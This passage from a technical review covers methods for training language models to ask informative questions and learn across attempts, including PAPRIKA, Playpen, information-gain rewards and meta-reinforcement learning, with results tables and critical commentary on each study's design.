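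This curriculum was tested only on the game of twenty questions. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training words into 477 easy, 726 medium and 296 hard ones. In each of three rounds, the model played 250 words 20 times each and then trained on the results, starting from the previous round's weights. The curriculum raised the average success rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with choosing words uniformly at random. It raised the share of words that the model guessed in at least one of four independent attempts by 3.3 points.

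These gains are modest and depend on having sensible sets of tasks. It is also unclear how well the rule would choose between different games, such as Wordle and customer service. The main training run didn't use the curriculum, since the model practised every training task.

### Results with new hidden answers

Tajwar and colleagues tested the model on new tasks from all ten groups, with four attempts at each. The average success rate across the groups rose by 47 per cent in relative terms, so a model that started by winning 40 per cent of games would end up winning about 59 per cent. Success improved in every group, and the fine-tuned model generally needed fewer turns. The model had already trained on the games in these tests, but the researchers also ran tests in which they left a whole group out of training.

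Part of the improvement may come from the model learning to format its messages correctly. In the six groups where the environment is a program, a message in the wrong format fails the whole task, and the winning episodes contain no such messages. A model could therefore score higher by imitating their format without choosing better actions. Tajwar and colleagues don't measure how much this contributes. Formatting is less likely to explain the gains in the four groups where GPT-4o-mini replies, because those games don't depend on strict formatting in the same way.

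Success rose further after the preference stage in all four groups where the researchers compared the model before and after it. They attribute the improvement to the losing episodes, but this stage also includes more supervised training on the fastest wins, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losing episodes. A model that continued with supervised training alone for the same number of steps would have been a closer comparison.

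Tajwar and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Llama on ordinary conversation, using 100,000 English exchanges between users and GPT-4 from the WildChat collection. Its performance fell in every task group. They suggest that these conversations reward coherent replies rather than information gathering, but also that this copy of the model may have broken down during training. The result rules out the possibility that any additional multi-turn text would have produced PAPRIKA's gains. However, it doesn't identify which part of the PAPRIKA data helped, because the two data sets differ in subject, purpose and author. The PAPRIKA data contains Llama's own messages rather than GPT-4's.

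Fine-tuning on the games barely changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks. Its score fell from 46.7 to 46.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and rose from 84.4 to 85.4 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions. Scores on science questions, hard mathematics problems and two tests of general conversation changed by similarly small amounts. Tajwar and colleagues see this as important for larger training runs, which would be less useful if learning to ask better questions made the model worse at other tasks.

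Tajwar and colleagues showed the improvement on the games for only one starting model, Llama. They didn't use PAPRIKA to train Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B, two open models of similar size, because they lacked the computing resources. Before any fine-tuning, both models did worse than Llama on the three task groups used to compare them.

### When the environment gives the answer away

When a language model plays the environment, its mistakes can corrupt both the training data and the test results. GPT-4o-mini sometimes announced success although the agent hadn't named the answer, and sometimes revealed the answer itself. Tajwar and colleagues call this "environment hacking", but the example they print looks more like an accident than a deliberate exploit. In a game of guess my city, the agent guessed Santiago de Cuba. GPT-4o-mini replied that this was wrong and that the city was Camagüey, despite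 an instruction never to reveal the name. The agent then repeated the name, and the episode counted as a success.

To catch false successes, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini in a separate conversation as a judge. On each turn, the judge decided whether the agent had found the answer, and the researchers discarded episodes that the judge rejected. In murder mystery, the judge was the only safeguard, because the environment was instructed to announce success after any final accusation, right or wrong.

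The printed instructions help explain why the judge missed the Camagüey leak. They contain the hidden answer and the agent's latest message, but none of the environment's earlier replies. The judge can therefore reject a false claim of success, but it can't detect that the agent learned the answer from a leak.

Tajwar and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen successful episodes from the four groups and found environment errors in three of them, or 1.5 per cent. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 4 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, the supervised data would contain around 160 false successes. A leak can do further damage in the preference stage if it turns a would-be failure into the quickest win.

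Errors this rare could not account for a 47 per cent improvement unless the fine-tuned model encountered them much more often than the original did. The researchers don't give separate rates for the two models. A stronger simulator would reduce the problem. In their experience, GPT-4o made these errors much less often than GPT-4o-mini, but it was too expensive to use for the whole project.

### Imitation, preferences and live play in Playpen

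Tajwar and colleagues chose DPO because it needs less computing power than online reinforcement learning, though they expected online reinforcement learning to give better results. In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) compared several training methods on the same Llama model. Their environment, Playpen, uses games played in conversation, not all of which involve asking questions. Three of the seven training games are versions of Wordle. Another is Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain related words and the other guesses it. In the other three, the players describe, draw or identify patterns, or share information to fill in a form.

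The researchers first trained a model to imitate about 7,000 examples from successful games played by many different models. They then trained this model further with two kinds of preference learning. One compared about 10,000 pairs of whole dialogues. The other used nearly 88,000 pairs of single turns, with each pair giving two alternative next moves in the same conversation.

The online reinforcement learning used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The model played each of 686 game set-ups eight times per pass, with GPT-4o-mini as its partner in the two-player games. Each game had its own reward. In Wordle, a win earned 1 and a loss earned 0, while in Taboo a correct guess on the $n$th turn earned $1/n$.

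The score for a set of games is the share that the model completes without breaking the rules, multiplied by the quality of its play in those games, usually its success rate. The table shows the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, rounded to whole points.

| Training | New instances of the training games | Games outside training | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 25 | 43 | 77 |
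| Imitation | 40 | 23 | 13 | 67 |
| Imitation, then whole-dialogue preferences | 32 | 20 | 9 | 68 |
| Imitation, then single-turn preferences | 33 | 21 | 11 | 71 |
| GRPO | 25 | 34 | 44 | 77 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24 | 32 | 42 | 76 |

Small differences in the table mean little because the scores are sensitive even to the choice of hardware. Horst and colleagues used one type of graphics processor for all the final game tests, but they found that some models' scores changed by up to 5 percentage points when they ran the same evaluation on different processors.

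Imitation doubled the score on the training games but didn't improve play in other games. Part of the large fall on MMLU-Pro probably reflects a problem with the form of the answers rather than a loss of knowledge. In another version of imitation training, which began with short exercises in following instructions, the score fell to 1.7. Random guessing would score far higher on a multiple-choice test, which suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in a form that could be scored. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the imitation-trained model improved from 40 to 47.

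In Playpen, preference learning lowered the scores that imitation had achieved, the opposite of what happened in PAPRIKA. Horst and colleagues suspect that the winning dialogues themselves became less probable, a problem that PAPRIKA's added supervised loss is meant to limit. PAPRIKA also used the model's own games and at most one pair per task, while Playpen drew its dialogues from other models and took its losing examples from the ten best performers. Horst and colleagues chose that setup because it gave the best results among the several sources and numbers of losing examples they tried. The two projects also trained on different games, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference matters most.

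Comparing single turns worked little better than comparing whole dialogues, although it should make it easier to credit individual moves. Horst and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every turn in a successful dialogue was a good one. This weakens the data because a wasted move in a winning game could still serve as the preferred example.

GRPO was the only method that improved the smaller model's score on games outside training, and it did so without harming its other skills. But most of that improvement came from finishing more games within the rules. In one game, the model explores a map and draws what it has seen so far in a strict format. The share of these games it completed rose from 20 to 78 per cent, but the quality of its play in the completed games rose by only about one point. The model improved more broadly in a text adventure, where it completed more games and the quality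 of its play rose by 11 points.

GRPO didn't improve information gathering in GuessWhat, the game closest to twenty questions. The player can ask up to seven yes-or-no questions to identify one of eight words, although three would be enough if each halved the remaining options. After GRPO, the share of games completed fell from 90 to 80 per cent, and the quality score fell from 12 to 10. After imitation training, quality rose to 31 and the share completed barely changed. A method can therefore improve the average score on unfamiliar games without teaching the model to ask better questions.

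GRPO didn't help with ordinary Wordle either, where both the original and the trained model had a quality score of 0. GRPO can't learn from a word if all eight attempts at it fail. The imitation data contained successful Wordle games by other models, but imitation raised the score only to about 1.

Model size affected the results of imitation. Imitation raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score from 37 to 54 on the training games and from 47 to 54 on games outside training, but its MMLU-Pro score still fell from 60 to 26. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO at this size, so their comparison of imitation with online reinforcement learning applies only to the 8-billion-parameter model.

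## Can a model be rewarded for the information its questions bring?

PAPRIKA and GRPO give credit to whole episodes, so neither can single out the question that decided a game. Several groups have tried scoring each question for the information it brings, so that the model gets feedback on every turn, even in games it loses. The score is hard to calculate, though, because it depends on which answers are still possible and on how the environment would reply.

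### What a score requires

To calculate the expected information gain of a question, a training program needs a list of possible answers, a probability for each one, and a model of the replies. Write $h$ for the game so far, $x$ for the question, $\theta$ for a possible hidden answer and $y$ for a reply. The expected gain in bits is

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \sum_\theta p(\theta\mid h)\sum_y p(y\mid\theta,x)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,x)}{p(y\mid h,x)} .$$

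The fraction compares how likely the reply is if $\theta$ is the hidden answer with how likely it is overall. If the two are equal for every $\theta$, the reply provides no information. For example, "Is it cute?" might get "yes" half the time for every animal. The reply would then be as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the gain would be zero.

The realised gain is the logarithm for the hidden answer and reply that occurred in one game. Suppose eight animals are equally likely and only one is a bird. Asking whether the animal is a bird has an expected gain of 0.54 bits, but its realised gain is 3 bits if the answer is "yes" and 0.19 bits if it is "no". A question that splits the animals four and four always brings 1 bit. A reward based on realised gain would therefore sometimes be three times as large for the worse question, and training would need many games to average out the luck.

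### Learning from pairs of questions

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024), in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, used expected information gain to build preference pairs. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat a list of eight candidates, such as four birds and four vegetables, and had it ask yes-or-no questions to find the hidden one. The same model also answered the questions and predicted the answer for each candidate, and they used these predictions to calculate the gain. The model kept proposing questions until one split the remaining candidates evenly.

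DPO then trained the model on 55,000 pairs of questions. In each pair, the preferred question split the candidates evenly and the rejected one was worth less than 0.8 bits. With eight candidates, a split of two and six is still worth 0.81 bits, so the rejected questions separated at most one candidate from the rest. The training therefore taught the model to avoid poor questions rather than to choose between good ones.

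The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate games that contained only even splits. The table shows the share of games each version won and the average information gained per question, in bits.

| Candidates | Original model | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the training categories | 56.7% / 0.34 | 46.6% / 0.41 | 68.9% / 0.45 |
| Everyday things from new categories | 51.1% / 0.29 | 42.2% / 0.31 | 61.1% / 0.40 |
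| Celebrities | 71.1% / 0.35 | 46.7% / 0.39 | 72.2% / 0.47 |

Imitation raised the average information gain but lowered the success rate. The gain may have risen partly because the average covers only games the model won, so a model that loses its harder games can appear to ask better questions. DPO improved both measures. The DPO model made more direct guesses than the original, but its questions about shared features split the candidates better. It also made better use of a "no" to its first question by asking about the remaining group of candidates.

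With a longer and more varied list of 29 candidates, DPO raised the success rate from 17.2 to 31.0 per cent, while the average information gain fell from 0.31 to 0.28 bits. The percentages match five and nine wins in 29 games, so the improvement could be chance.

### Information rewards in live play

A program can use expected gain without training by having a model propose several questions each turn and picking the one with the highest score. This is slow because the program has to list possible answers and predict the replies before every question. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, moved the calculation into training, so the trained model can choose a question directly. They used this method, ASIG, to train two Qwen2.5 models on the game of twenty questions, with hidden answers from 20 categories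 such as fruit, rivers and TV shows. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the replies.

ASIG scores a question using the beliefs of the model in training. The model lists possible answers, removes those that contradict earlier replies, and predicts the reply to the question for each of 15 sampled from the rest. The reward is the expected information gain plus the outcome rewards for the current question and the next two. The outcome reward gives 5 points for naming the answer and deducts 1 for any other question. In early tests, the models rarely guessed, so Hartmann and colleagues used only the outcome reward for the first half of training and added the information reward afterwards.

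The table shows the percentage of games won in two categories not used in training. BED-LLM is a method that calculates the gain during play.

| Model and category | Before training | After ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

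ASIG more than doubled the smaller model's success rate but helped the larger one much less. BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long per game. Neither model improved much on MediQ, a simulated medical interview that ends in a multiple-choice question. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 54.1 to 54.2 per cent for the larger one.

These results don't show how much the information reward contributed, because the outcome reward applied throughout training. Hartmann and colleagues leave that question to future work. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) trained another small model using a version of ASIG without the outcome reward. When neither model reasoned before asking, the trained model did no better than the original, which gives some reason to doubt that the information reward helps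 much on its own.

Kriz and colleagues' method, AR-BED, also uses only an information reward, but the reward doesn't depend on the beliefs of the model being trained. They calculate it over a fixed list of 200 animals, all equally likely at the start, using GPT-5's estimates of how probable "yes", "no" and "maybe" are for each animal. The model writes out its reasoning before each question, and training reinforces both the reasoning and the question. They trained Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, starting from 1,200 positions in games that GPT-5 had played.

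The trained model won 43.3 per cent of games with animals that had not been hidden answers in training. It also won more often than the original model with plants, celebrities and countries. These three categories are a stricter test, because those animals were still on the list used to determine the rewards. Reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the original model won fewer games when it reasoned than when it didn't.

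Kriz and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on a medical version of Twenty Questions and tested it on MediQ. GPT-5 made the diagnosis from the conversation, so only the quality of the questions could affect the result. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 per cent on 95 skin cases and from 84.8 to 90.2 per cent on 92 cases from specialties not covered in training. The gains amount to four and five more correct diagnoses, which is encouraging but too few to estimate the benefit reliably.

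The researchers also compared expected with realised gain as the reward. With expected gain, the model won 43.3 per cent of animal games and averaged 0.48 bits per question, compared with 34.0 per cent and 0.42 bits with realised gain. Expected gain was also better for plants and countries, but realised gain was better for celebrities, where the model won 23.3 per cent of games, compared with 17.3 per cent with expected gain.

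Less dependence on luck is one likely reason for the overall advantage. Another is that only 100 of the 200 animals served as hidden answers, which can distort the realised reward. Suppose 20 of the 200 animals live in the sea and all 20 are among the hidden answers. The scoring model assigns a 10 per cent probability to a "yes" to "Does it live in the sea?", but "yes" is the correct answer in 20 per cent of games. The realised reward then averages 0.79 bits, although the expected gain over the full list is 0.47 bits. Kriz and colleagues derive this distortion mathematically and say their experiment doesn't establish luck as the only cause of the difference.

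### A slow planner as a teacher

A method that calculates information gain during play can also produce training data for a faster model. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a program that tracks explicit probabilities about a user's situation. For a patient with headaches, a language model proposes unknown factors, such as whether the attacks are acute, chronic or episodic. It drafts questions and labels each possibility as likely, neutral or unlikely. Ordinary code turns the labels into probabilities, picks the question with the highest expected information gain, and updates the probabilities after the reply. If the remaining questions are unlikely to settle the matter in time, the program adds another factor.

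Echarghaoui and colleagues ran this program with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and used the results to train Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to question simulated patients before answering a multiple-choice medical question. They first trained Llama to imitate the program's questions and a short summary of its beliefs. They then trained one copy further with DPO, using pairs of the most and least informative questions at each point. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the drop in the Qwen model's uncertainty about the answer options after each reply.

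After 25 questions, the Qwen model read the conversation and chose an answer. It was right in 67.5 per cent of cases when the original Llama asked the questions, 72.9 per cent after imitation, 74.8 per cent after DPO and 75.6 per cent after reinforcement learning. These are averages over 18 training runs for each method, but all the runs drew on the same 140 patients. Most of the improvement came from imitation, and the information-based preferences and rewards added two to three points.

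The original Llama typically repeated the same two or three questions over 25 turns. Imitation raised the number of different questions to about five, and the other two methods raised it to about seven. Some of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than from choosing the most informative question. The reinforcement learning reward included a penalty for repeated questions, and training with that penalty alone would help separate the two effects.

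### When the next question isn't the whole plan

Maximising the immediate gain from each question can be a poor plan if some actions make better questions possible later. Suppose a technician has two turns to find which of eight equally likely parts has failed. An ordinary test halves the possibilities, which gives 1 bit of information. Opening the service menu reveals nothing about the fault, but it unlocks a diagnostic that identifies the faulty part, which gives 3 bits. A greedy technician would run two ordinary tests, gain 2 bits and still have two suspects, while one who opened the menu first could run the diagnostic on the second turn and find the fault.

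A reward for one-step gain gives opening the menu a score of zero, so training would discourage it. Kriz and colleagues can also count the gain from later questions, discounted by $\gamma$ for each turn of delay. Over two turns, starting with a test is worth $1+\gamma$, while opening the menu is worth $3\gamma$. Opening the menu scores higher only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5, the value the researchers used in twenty questions. It also earns the full $3\gamma$ only if the model then runs the diagnostic, because the model in training plays the next turn itself. A model that hasn't yet learned to use the diagnostic would get little reward for unlocking it.

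To test whether a model can learn such a plan, Kriz and colleagues adapted the Cube-NM task. Each patient has one of 32 diseases. There are 24 disease tests in three blocks of eight, and only one block works for any given patient. A further test shows which block works but gives no information about the disease. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, for one-step gain and another for two-step gain with a discount of 0.9.

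The two-step copy learned to start with the uninformative test almost every time. A program then worked out the most probable disease from each copy's test results. After one test, the program was right in 3.1 per cent of cases for the two-step copy, the same as blind guessing, and 5.2 per cent for the one-step copy. After five tests, it was right in 75.0 per cent of cases for the two-step copy and 30.2 per cent for the one-step copy. Each copy was trained only once, but the gap is large and is expected from the structure of the task.

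In twenty questions, looking ahead made little difference. From the same 180 positions, a model trained for two-step gain collected about 0.017 bits more per question over the next three questions than the one-step model. Players can ask any question at any time, so asking one question doesn't make others available. The order can still matter when some groups of animals are harder to split than others. In simulations with GPT-5, choosing the first question for its gain over three questions left an average of 18.0 possible animals, compared with 20.3 when choosing for immediate gain alone.

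Echarghaoui and colleagues prove that greedy selection collects on average at least 63 per cent of the information in the best fixed set of the same number of questions. The proof assumes that the list of questions stays the same and that the replies are independent once the hidden state is known. Unlocking breaks the first assumption, because the diagnostic isn't on the list at the start. If the diagnostic could distinguish 1,024 possible faults, it would provide 10 bits, but the greedy technician would still collect only 2 bits in two turns.

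### Measuring progress towards a known answer

In training, the program often has the correct answer, so it can use a simpler measure that doesn't need a list of alternatives. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), a 2025 method for training search agents. IGPO rewards each turn for raising the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. If that probability starts at 10 per cent and is 10, 40 and 90 per cent after three successive searches, the gains are 0, 30 and 50 percentage points. The first search gets no immediate reward, even if it found a name that the second search needed.

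IGPO calculates these probabilities with the model being trained, so the same search can earn a different reward as the weights change. Li and colleagues see this as a weakness, and their method, CIGAsk, uses a frozen copy of the model. CIGAsk trains a model to ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. For example, a user might ask for a company's operating loss without giving the year, when a table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019.

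CIGAsk measures the value of a clarifying question by comparing the probability that a frozen model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation. The information reward is proportional to the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the reply raises the probability from 20 to 80 per cent, the gain is 2 bits. A vague request for "more context" that leads the user to repeat the original question receives almost no reward.

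This reward can teach a model how to ask, but it doesn't affect attempts in which the model asks nothing. A separate bonus teaches the model when to ask, using labels that mark each training request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 points for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial reports, with GPT-4o as the user. The table shows the results of removing parts of the reward. The answer score measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1.

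| Reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without bonus for when to ask | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Correct answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus accounts for most of the change in how often the model asks. The effect of the information reward on answers is less certain, because each figure comes from one training run. When the researchers reduced the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1, the answer score fell to 0.702, lower than with no bonus. If the bonus helped steadily, a small one should still do better than none, so differences of a few points between versions may be partly chance. The information reward had a much larger effect on a 3-billion-parameter model. Without it, that model asked at a similar rate but rarely answered correctly afterwards.

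### When the scoring model is wrong

Every information reward depends on what its scorer assumes about the possible answers. Kriz and colleagues deliberately tested a poor assumption by scoring questions against a list of 100 mammals, while they told the model in training that the hidden answer could be any animal. "Is it a mammal?" is a good opening question, but it earned nothing because every animal on the list was a mammal. The model won 16.7 per cent of animal games, against 41.3 per cent for a model trained with 100 varied animals. It did worse even when the hidden animal was a mammal. The hidden animal had also always been a mammal in its training games, so the faulty scores may not explain the whole gap.

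Kriz and colleagues argue that researchers can correct such gaps when the scoring model is separate from the model in training. Expanding their varied list from 100 to 200 animals raised success with plants from 28.0 to 40.7 per cent, but success with animals rose only from 41.3 to 43.3 per cent. ASIG has no separate scoring model, so if the model in training never generates "okapi" as a possibility, its questions get no credit for distinguishing an okapi from a giraffe.

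Li and colleagues prefer to use a frozen scorer, and they tested this choice by letting the model being trained calculate its own information reward instead. The answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the model asked about only 23.3 per cent of ambiguous requests. This supports their criticism of IGPO's design, but they didn't test IGPO itself, which trains models to search rather than to ask users questions.

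Bad replies from the simulated user can also distort the reward. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter model as the user, the answer score hardly changed, at 0.783. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell to 0.677. In eight conversations the researchers checked by hand, the smaller model described its own intention correctly only once, so a good question would often have earned no reward.

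The uncertainty reward that Echarghaoui and colleagues used has another weakness, because it measures the scoring model's confidence without checking whether its diagnosis is correct. A reply that makes the model nearly certain of a wrong diagnosis earns a high reward, while one that lowers its confidence in a wrong diagnosis earns none. CIGAsk and IGPO avoid this problem, but they require the correct answer during training.

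### Information that isn't worth having

A question can be informative without helping with the task. A doctor might learn a great deal about the pattern of a patient's headaches without changing their view of which of four treatments is best. The reward's designer therefore has to choose what the information should be about. Echarghaoui and colleagues used information about the patient's overall situation for their preference pairs and information about the answer options for their reinforcement learning reward. The final accuracies, 74.8 and 75.6 per cent, are too close to show that one is better.

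An information reward also gives a model little reason to finish. When two answers are left, for instance, another question earns the same reward as a guess. Hartmann and colleagues regard asking good questions and knowing when to commit to an answer as separate skills, so they kept an outcome reward for the second.

Each extra question also takes the user time and effort. ASIG's one-point deduction accounts for this simply, but AR-BED's reward has no such deduction, and the student in the BALAR experiments always asks 25 questions. CIGAsk penalises needless questions but still produced many of them. About 16 per cent of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, so at the rates in the table, roughly three in five of the requests that prompted a question were already clear. The information reward may have contributed, since it also rewards questions about clear requests when the replies are helpful.

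The results also depend on the starting model. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, it asked questions in response to 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones. They recommend that anyone deploying such a model adjust the size of the bonus to suit their users. Adjusting it changes how strongly training favours asking at all, but the bonus is the same whether the model asks one question or three.

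## How is a model trained to use one attempt to improve the next?

Information rewards help a model choose better questions within a single attempt. If the model can try the same task several times, a failed attempt can also be useful, because it may reveal where a mine is or which search terms lead nowhere. But having this experience in context doesn't reliably help models. *VRL-Bench* (2026) compares retrying without any memory to three methods that carry written lessons from one attempt to the next, allowing up to six attempts either way. It tests three models on each of two sets of web and computer tasks. No method raised the success rate in all six combinations of model and task set. The most successful raised it in five, and the least successful in only two.

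Jiang and colleagues also found that written reflections between attempts did not help Qwen3-4B before they trained it. The model solved 12.1 per cent of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with reflections and 12.9 per cent without. Meta-reinforcement learning tries to teach models to use one attempt to improve the next by basing the reward on a whole trial instead of a single episode.

### Giving early moves credit for later success

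Jiang and colleagues' method, LaMer, allows up to three episodes per trial, each starting from the same initial state. After a failed episode, the model is prompted to write a reflection that identifies its mistakes and gives an improved plan. In the next episode, the model can read its reflections and the transcripts of its earlier attempts. The trial ends as soon as the model succeeds.

A move on turn $t$ of episode $n$ gets credit for everything that follows it in the trial:

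$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)} .$$

Here $N$ is the maximum number of episodes, $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in the current episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later episode, and $\gamma$ is the cross-episode discount. A success earns 10 points and a failure earns 0. Suppose the model fails twice and then succeeds. With the default $\gamma$ of 0.6, and ignoring the discount for turns within an episode, the moves in the third episode get 10 points, those in the second get 6, and those in the first get 3.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give 0 points to the moves in both failed episodes.

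LaMer also trains the reflections, using the reward from the episode that follows each one. Jiang and colleagues updated the weights with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares different moves made from the same state.

Lin and colleagues deliberately made their method, ORBIT, simpler. The model always plays three episodes, even if it solves the task in the first, and the trial's score is the number of successful episodes. ORBIT has no discount and no separate reflection step. The researchers keep the full transcript in the context and instruct the model at the start that it will face the same task repeatedly and should use what it learned earlier.

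One of ORBIT's training games is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that draws its moves from a fixed but hidden distribution. Each episode lasts five rounds. If the opponent favors rock in the first episode, the model can play more paper in the next two.

ORBIT applies GRPO to whole trials, comparing four on the same task. If a trial has more successes than average, training makes every move in it more likely, including the moves in a failed first episode. LaMer assigns credit only slightly more precisely, because all the moves in a failed episode receive the same later reward.

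Context length limits how far ORBIT can extend this training. Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes because the Qwen3 models they trained have a context limit of 32,768 tokens, and a trial that exceeds it earns no reward.

### Which plan does each objective favour?

These scoring rules can favour different behaviour on the same task. Suppose a model can follow one of two plans. Plan A tries to win immediately, and succeeds 40 per cent of the time on the first attempt and 45 per cent of the time on each later attempt if it has not yet succeeded. Plan B uses the first attempt mainly to gather information, and succeeds only 10 per cent of the time at first but 90 per cent of the time on each later attempt. Under either plan, a model that has solved the task once can solve it again whenever it tries.

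With two episodes and a reward of 1 for success, LaMer's objective values the plans at

$$A: 0.4 + \gamma(0.6\times0.45), \qquad B: 0.1 + \gamma(0.9\times0.9).$$

Plan B is better if $\gamma$ is above 0.56. A third episode raises this threshold to 0.60 because the extra chance helps plan A more. Plan A fails both of the first two attempts in 33 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for plan B. LaMer's default discount of 0.6 is therefore very close to the break-even point in this example.

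ORBIT counts successes, which changes the result because an early success can be repeated. Over two episodes, plan A averages $0.4+0.67=1.07$ successes and plan B averages $0.1+0.91=1.01$. Over three, plan B averages more, with 2.00 successes to plan A's 1.89. Lin and colleagues describe the aim as reducing regret, which is the reward lost compared with a player who already knows the best policy. In a long trial, plan A averages 1.33 failures before its first success and plan B averages 1, so plan B has lower regret.

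| What earns the reward | Two episodes, A / B | Three episodes, A / B |
|---|---|---|
| First success, discounted by 0.6 per episode (LaMer) | 0.562 / 0.586 | 0.615 / 0.615 |
| Number of successes (ORBIT) | 1.07 / 1.01 | 1.89 / 2.00 |
| Success in the last episode only | 0.67 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.99 |

Rewarding only the last episode gives the strongest incentive to probe, since a failure before then costs nothing. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, describe their method this way, but its formulas are less clear-cut. MAGE rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. If the three episodes earn $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, the improvements add up to

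$$r_1 + (r_2-r_1) + (r_3-r_2) = r_3 ,$$

which is indeed the reward for the last episode. However, the credit that MAGE uses to update the model discounts later improvements by 0.6 per episode. With the usual form of discounting, a move in the first episode gets credit for

$$r_1 + 0.6(r_2-r_1) + 0.36(r_3-r_2) = 0.4r_1 + 0.24r_2 + 0.36r_3 .$$

The first episode then counts slightly more than the last. The formula as printed adds the third episode's improvement twice, which would change the weights to 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72, but success in the first episode would still count.

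In the example of the two plans, the usual form of discounting makes MAGE's objective identical to LaMer's. Once a task is solved, it stays solved, so the only improvement comes with the first success. The objectives differ when a model can succeed and then fail, as it might against an opponent. LaMer ends the trial at the first win, while MAGE deducts reward if the model wins one game and loses the next.

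As in PAPRIKA, training can reinforce plan B only if the model sometimes tries it.

### What three attempts achieve with LaMer

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer mainly with Qwen3-4B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off. In Sokoban, the model pushes two boxes onto targets on a 6 by 6 grid without trapping them against a wall. In MineSweeper, it must uncover every safe square on a 6 by 6 board with three mines. In Webshop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that meets a description, such as non-slip men's loafers in a particular colour and size for under 70 dollars.

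The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved within three attempts. GiGPO was the strongest method that did not use meta-reinforcement learning. The two GiGPO rows use the same trained models, while each LaMer row comes from a separate training run.

| Training | What the model sees from earlier attempts | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | Nothing | 44.1 | 55.1 | 75.2 |
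| GiGPO | Transcripts and reflections | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer | Transcripts and reflections (default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |
| LaMer | Transcripts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| LaMer | Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |

In the main comparison, LaMer beat the GiGPO model by 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and Webshop gains.) This lead partly reflects access to more information, because the GiGPO model could not see its earlier attempts. Jiang and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which the GiGPO model had the same kind of memory. LaMer still led clearly, by 8 points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 15 on Webshop.

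The comparison doesn't show why LaMer is better, though. The GiGPO model had never practised with reflections, whereas LaMer had practised both writing and using them. Some of LaMer's advantage may come from this practice rather than from choosing more informative first attempts.

Both methods used a similar amount of training data. For each task, GiGPO used 24 separate attempts per update, and LaMer used eight trials of up to three episodes each. LaMer took about twice as long to train because it had to finish one episode before starting the next, while ordinary reinforcement learning can run all its attempts at the same time.

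The three tasks also test different skills. A failed game of MineSweeper reveals the position of a mine, which the model can avoid when it restarts from the same state. Webshop hides the product pages until the model opens them. In Sokoban, the model sees the whole board, so a failed attempt can only show that a plan was bad. LaMer's gain on Sokoban is evidence that the model learned to correct its plans, but not that it learned to gather information.

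LaMer also outperformed GiGPO with Llama-3.1-8B, so its benefit isn't specific to Qwen. It solved 65.6 per cent of MineSweeper boards within three attempts, compared with 42.2 per cent for GiGPO. On Sokoban the figures were 20.3 and 6.3 per cent, although most of that gap was already present on the first attempt.

### More varied attempts

A model that repeats the same attempt gains little from extra tries. To measure variety, Jiang and colleagues sampled several attempts at each task, grouped those with identical states and moves, and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the attempts differ more.

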